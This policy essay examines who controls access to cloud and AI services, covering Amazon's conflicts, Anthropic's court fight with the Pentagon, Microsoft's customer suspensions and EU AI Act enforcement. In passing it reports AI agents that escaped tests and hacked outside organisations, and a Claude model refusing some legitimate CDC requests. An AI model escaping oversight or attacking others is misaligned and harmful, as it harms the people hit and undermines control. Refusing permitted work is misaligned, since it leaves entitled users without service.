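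The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* points out that large cloud companies supply, buy from, compete with and invest in the same businesses. Amazon, for example, sells access to Claude through Bedrock, rents computing power to Anthropic and owns part of the company, but also sells its own competing models. Amazon's researchers also wrote the report on Fable 5 that led to the US order of June 2026.

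The shutdown cost Amazon money as an investor and a reseller, and may have helped it as a competitor. Nothing published shows that Amazon meant to harm Anthropic, and a company that hosts a model has good reasons to test it. But outsiders can't tell which of Amazon's interests guided a decision. Such conflicts of interest have affected customers before. According to the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, the US Federal Trade Commission found that when chips were scarce, big cloud providers had favoured large companies they'd invested in over smaller start-ups.

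### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic is also a gatekeeper, and in early 2026 it refused to let the US military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had relaxed its usual rules for the Pentagon, even allowing offensive cyber operations, but its terms still banned those two uses. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic kept the bans, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind.

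On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential to it. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. It rested on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each law in a different court.

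Pentagon officials said they feared Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't. Anthropic hands over a finished model and afterwards can't change it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asks it. The version for national security users scores requests for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the scoring software can't block anything. So the two bans were only promises in a contract. With a model served through an API, by contrast, Anthropic has direct control, and it could switch off Fable 5 for everyone in one evening.

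Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no basis for believing that Anthropic would. The law also didn't allow Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The Pentagon's case was further weakened because one of its negotiators had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say that they were "very close" to a contract.

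The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the law in this case is broader, covering the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, and accepted that Anthropic probably meant well. But Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the judges wrote that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that are never updated.

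Jones Walker, a law firm, expected the technical argument for the designation to fail if the appeals court agreed with Lin about deployed models. The majority avoided that result by considering the next version as well as the installed one. The two courts therefore disagreed less about the technology than their rulings suggest. A customer with its own copy of a model is safe from a sudden shutdown but still depends on the developer for improvements.

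The appeals ruling is hard to limit to Anthropic, because every AI developer shapes its models through training. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. She argued that the law was meant for deceptive and subversive acts, not for a supplier that openly enforces its terms. The CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar argument on behalf of technology companies, which have an obvious interest in it.

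The Pentagon still has some reason to worry about depending on a supplier's judgement. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. A military can reasonably refuse to buy a model that might refuse requests in an emergency. But the Pentagon could have bought another model without labelling Anthropic a security risk. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, so Anthropic's refusal didn't leave the military without AI.

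Anthropic also complained that it got no chance to respond before the designation took effect. Lin agreed that this was unlawful and saw no urgency that could excuse it. The appeals court called any error harmless, because Anthropic had since answered the Pentagon's evidence and Hegseth had rejected its arguments on 3 June, three months after the designation.

Anthropic had asked the appeals court to suspend the designation during the case. The court refused in April, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court issued its final ruling 200 days after Anthropic filed the case, even on an accelerated schedule.

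Lin's decision cancelled one designation, and the other remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are a small sample. The court had not announced a decision by mid-November.

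### Microsoft and two of its customers

Most customers have less influence over a provider than the Pentagon does. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns 49%. Within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara said it had paid for its licences and that only European law, not Indian or American law, could explain the decision. It sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after cutting them off. Nayara had meanwhile turned to Rediff, an Indian company, for email.

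Microsoft could make this decision without looking at Nayara's data, because Nayara's name was on a public list. But it had to judge whether EU sanctions obliged an American company to stop serving a customer in India. Microsoft quickly reversed the suspension, which suggests that the answer was not obvious, or that the lawsuit made the suspension not worth continuing.

The second case concerned what a customer was storing. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, kept a huge collection of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, opened a review and announced on 25 September that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

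Microsoft said it had not opened the customer's files. It relied on its own business records, which included the ministry's storage use in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Those records supported parts of the Guardian's account, but storage use alone couldn't have shown that the files were phone calls. An earlier review, published in May, had found no evidence that the Israeli military used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft acted on the surveillance only after journalists found people who knew about it.

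According to the Guardian, the unit moved the collection out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to AWS. Microsoft cut the unit off seven weeks after that article, and the unit lost Microsoft's help but kept the data. Nayara had less warning, though nobody accused it of misusing Microsoft's software.

### The European Commission and the AI developers

The EU can regulate American developers because they sell to Europeans, wherever their servers are. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and, if it finds a serious risk, require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

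The first serious use of these powers may concern the AI agents that broke out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked other organisations. The Commission sent both companies questions in October, partly to find out whether the attacks had affected anyone in the EU. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

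The companies may have a good defence. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, since it exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the agents reached the real world by accident, so it is unclear whether the incidents count as such testing. The Commission has a better argument under another part of the Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess the risks of developing them as well as selling them. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess such risks. This argument is weaker if the model that escaped was never on sale in Europe.

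The Commission's procedure is much slower than the one the US government used in June. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack in July, and by early December the Commission had not opened a case. But the Commission has to tell a company what it suspects and hear its answer before fining it, and the company can then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. A slow procedure is tolerable for deciding whether to punish a past failure, but it would be much less suitable for responding to an attack in progress.

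The Commission also can't resolve the European complaint about lack of access to Mythos. It can take a model off the market and demand access to test one, but it can't make Anthropic sell Mythos to a European power company that wants to find flaws in its own software.

### Remedies and what they cost

None of these disputes had a quick, neutral way to decide who was right. Some remedies would change how a company or government cuts off access, and others would give customers alternative providers.

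| Remedy | Who might have benefited | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds set out in law | Nayara | New kinds of harm may fall outside them |
| Advance notice with reasons | Users of Fable 5 | Wrongdoers get time to copy data or finish an attack |
| Fast appeal | Anthropic, in the Pentagon case | Expert judges, and the risk of restoring a dangerous user's access |
| Interoperability | Customers who want to change providers | Customers can escape a ban more easily too |
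| Separation of businesses | Developers who compete with their own cloud provider | Less investment from cloud companies |
| Domestic cloud | Countries that rely on foreign providers | High spending, and more power for the home government |

Statutory grounds would replace the wide discretion that AWS's contract gave it over Parler, but they would work only if legislators worded them carefully. The appeals court upheld the exclusion of a company whose good intentions it did not doubt, because a law against supply-chain sabotage included the verb "manipulate". A narrow list of grounds would have avoided that result, but it might not have covered the threats that led Cloudflare to block Kiwi Farms.

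A notice requirement needs an exception for emergencies, and both Hegseth and the Commerce Department claimed to face one. If whoever wants to act also decides what counts as an emergency, the exception can easily become the normal procedure. One solution would be to allow an immediate cut-off but make it expire after, say, five days unless the company or agency that ordered it gives its evidence to an independent judge.

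An appeal does little good if the harm is over before the court rules. A court that needed 200 days would have ruled on the June order about six months after the order had ended. Faster decisions would require judges who understand the technology and can see secret evidence, and governments would have to pay for them even in years with few cases. Judges who decide quickly will also sometimes be wrong. Still, faster appeals and advance notice would probably cost much less than reorganising the cloud industry.

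Interoperability means making services similar enough for a customer to move between them. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator wants the law to require this, partly because providers charge an "egress fee" to move data out. At an illustrative 5 cents a gigabyte, a company with 100 terabytes would pay:

100,000 gigabytes × $0.05 = $5,000

That fee would annoy a start-up but wouldn't stop a bank from leaving. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also said in 2024 that they would waive it for customers who leave completely. The greater expense is usually rewriting software that depends on one provider's tools. Common standards would reduce that expense, and would have helped Nayara. But they would also help a customer in Unit 8200's position, so a government that wants cloud providers to enforce its rules should expect to lose some control if it makes switching easier.

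The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator also proposes separating cloud companies' different businesses, as American law has sometimes done with utilities, and requiring them to treat customers neutrally. If Amazon couldn't sell its own models or own part of Anthropic, nobody would have to wonder about its motives for reporting a jailbreak. But training advanced models is expensive, and Anthropic and OpenAI would each lose one of their largest investors. A neutrality rule would also need an exception for harmful customers, or the provider could no longer enforce its own ban on mass surveillance. The proposed KYC checks would expand providers' role as gatekeepers, making a good procedure for challenging their decisions more important.

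A domestic cloud protects a country from the decisions of a foreign company and that company's government. In the 2023 count, the 27 EU countries had 11 cloud regions with AI chips, all owned by American or Chinese companies, so replacing them would be expensive. European providers would still need chips, mostly from Nvidia, and the US could attach conditions to those as it did in Malaysia. They would also need a model, and if they used an American company's model through its API, that company could still cut them off. An open-weight model would avoid this, though the best ones are some months behind. The home government could also give orders to a domestic provider more easily, which would benefit only people who trust that government more than a foreign provider such as Microsoft.
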